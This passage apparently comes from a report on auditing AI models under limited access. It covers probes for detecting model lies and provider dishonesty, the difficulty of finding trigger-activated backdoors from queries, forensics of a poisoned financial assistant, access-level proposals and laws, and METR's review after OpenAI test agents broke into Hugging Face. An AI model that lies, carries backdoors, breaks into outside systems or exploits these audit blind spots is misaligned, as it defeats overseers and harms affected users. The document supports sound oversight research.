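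The second audit tested whether a probe could detect a dishonest provider who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. With only the final prediction, the probe's AUC stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, however much data it had. Access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The probe worked without a copy of the model. An auditor who has a trusted copy could run the same input through it and compare the responses.

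In the third, the probe had to recognise lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights.

| Labelled transcripts for training the probe | Deepest access | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Text and log-probabilities | 0.90 |
| 100 | One hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data therefore didn't quite make up for the missing layer, though it could for Mistral, one of the four models. Further layers added 0.01 or less on average. The probes also learned something specific to the lies in their training data. With the most data and full access, their AUC averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie, but only 0.67 on kinds they hadn't seen. Extra training data often slightly lowered their AUC on the unseen kinds.

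None of the three audits tested for hidden changes, so their results don't show how much extra data would make up for not having the weights when looking for one. The classifiers in the first two audits have five inputs and, counting biases, 865 weights each. The smallest language model in the third is more than 20 million times larger. Goyal and colleagues say their curves don't represent all audit tasks, and that the question remains open for large models and a wider range of audits. In the second and third audits, "more data" also means more labelled examples for training the probe, but an auditor looking for an unknown change has no labelled examples of it.

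Charnock and colleagues conclude that one kind of access generally can't substitute for another. For example, they expect a backdoor to be very hard to find from queries, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. The two papers are compatible, because more data helps when the model's outputs contain the missing information, as they do for the fairness gap, but the outputs contain no information about a backdoor if the queries miss its trigger.

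### What partial access adds

Log-probabilities make change tests cheaper and more sensitive, but they don't help the auditor find a rare trigger.

Activations, the intermediate values inside the model, can reveal changes that no query can. The networks $3\max(0,2x-1)$ and $0.75\max(0,8x-4)$ give the same output for every $x$, but at $x=1$ the hidden neuron's value is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Activations could also show an extra calculation, such as a signature check, running beside the original network. But the auditor sees activations only for the inputs it sends. In AuditBench, white-box tools mostly did no better than the best query tools.

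An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can look for dormant capabilities and compare how the served model and a trusted copy respond to the same training.

An earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the model, gives the auditor a reference that can answer new prompts. If the auditor can also compare the weights of two checkpoints, subtracting one set from the other shows whether they differ and in which layers, but not how the difference affects the model's outputs. Replacing the weights (3, 2, −1) with (0.75, 8, −4), as in the two networks above, moves them a distance of 7.1 and changes no output. Changing only the bias, from −1 to −1.1, moves them a distance of 0.1 and lowers the output at $x=1$ from 3 to 2.7. The auditor therefore still has to test the model's behaviour, though knowing which layers changed may suggest where to start.

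Training data can show where a behaviour came from, for example if someone added poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set. A clean dataset is weaker evidence, because the provider may have left something out and a signature-activated backdoor doesn't need any training data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, show how access limits what an investigator can say about causes. They imagine an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Three parties investigate:

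- The model's provider has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence.
- The firm has its own logs and documents. It finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a conclusion of medium confidence.
- A regulator with only inputs and outputs can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in what it was given to read.

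The provider has already updated the model by the time the regulator investigates, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for attestation that ties each observed answer to a model version, its configuration and the documents it retrieved. They advise investigators to present black-box findings as findings about behaviour and to state the uncertainty. In their view, even comparing the weights with a known good version suggests a cause but does not automatically prove it.

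### Access levels and the law in late 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL) for tests of dangerous capabilities, and Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels (AAL) for audits of whole companies. Both proposals define levels of access, and each level adds to the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Time | Use in finding hidden changes |
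|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training | At least 20 business days | Gives the auditor references to compare with |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, control of sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | At least 20 business days | Allows more sensitive change tests |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, all logits | Over 20 business days | Allows comparison of internal values |
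| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, with logits | Weeks to a few months | Relies heavily on what the company says |
| AAL-2 | Some internal values | Months | Checks that the audited model is the deployed one |
| AAL-3 | Full access to all models | Several years | Monitors for drift and undisclosed training |
| AAL-4 | Inspection of weights and deployment settings, with hardware attestation | Continuous | Aims to detect deliberate deception |

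The two schemes define "black-box" access differently. AAL-1 includes logits, while AL1 excludes even log-probabilities. An audit report should therefore specify exactly what the interface returned.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (the most capable systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost \$300,000 to \$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit \$1 million or more. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Charnock and colleagues write that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model.

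The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code doesn't specify what this means in practice, but it refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and acknowledge that other readings are possible. The code also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. If evaluators get more time, though, the developer may change the model considerably before release. Evaluators would then need a change test to find out whether their results still apply.

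Goyal and colleagues discuss a provision of California's SB 53 that requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" but does not address auditors' access. The law defines these incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require an annual independent audit of any developer that, over three years, had more than \$50 million in revenue and spent at least \$1 billion on AI development. The auditor would be entitled to timely access to all "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could require auditors to work on its premises, and could restrict copying and note-taking.

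For developers with more than \$5 billion in revenue and at least \$10 billion in spending, the bill adds continuing assessment by a licensed verifier with similar access. The verifier's reports would have to describe any material limit on that access. Neither access clause mentions weights, so auditors and companies could disagree about whether "systems" includes them.

Elsewhere, the bill would make any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. This would cover a backdoor planted by an intruder, but not a change the company made on purpose. Developers would also have to publish a report on any "substantial modification", but the bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a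 new risk assessment, so an unannounced round of fine-tuning might not qualify.

Representatives introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor, says the bill would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

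### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Without such a law, the company usually sets the terms of an audit. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They addressed seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, about a period that OpenAI chose. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

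The investigators couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore lacked the access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum for an audit, and had no direct way to test whether anyone had altered the model. They did have evidence not available in an ordinary query-only audit, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

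The external auditors couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. A check like this could reveal missing records, but not how the model would behave in a new situation.

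OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also says that it stands by its findings, but that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.
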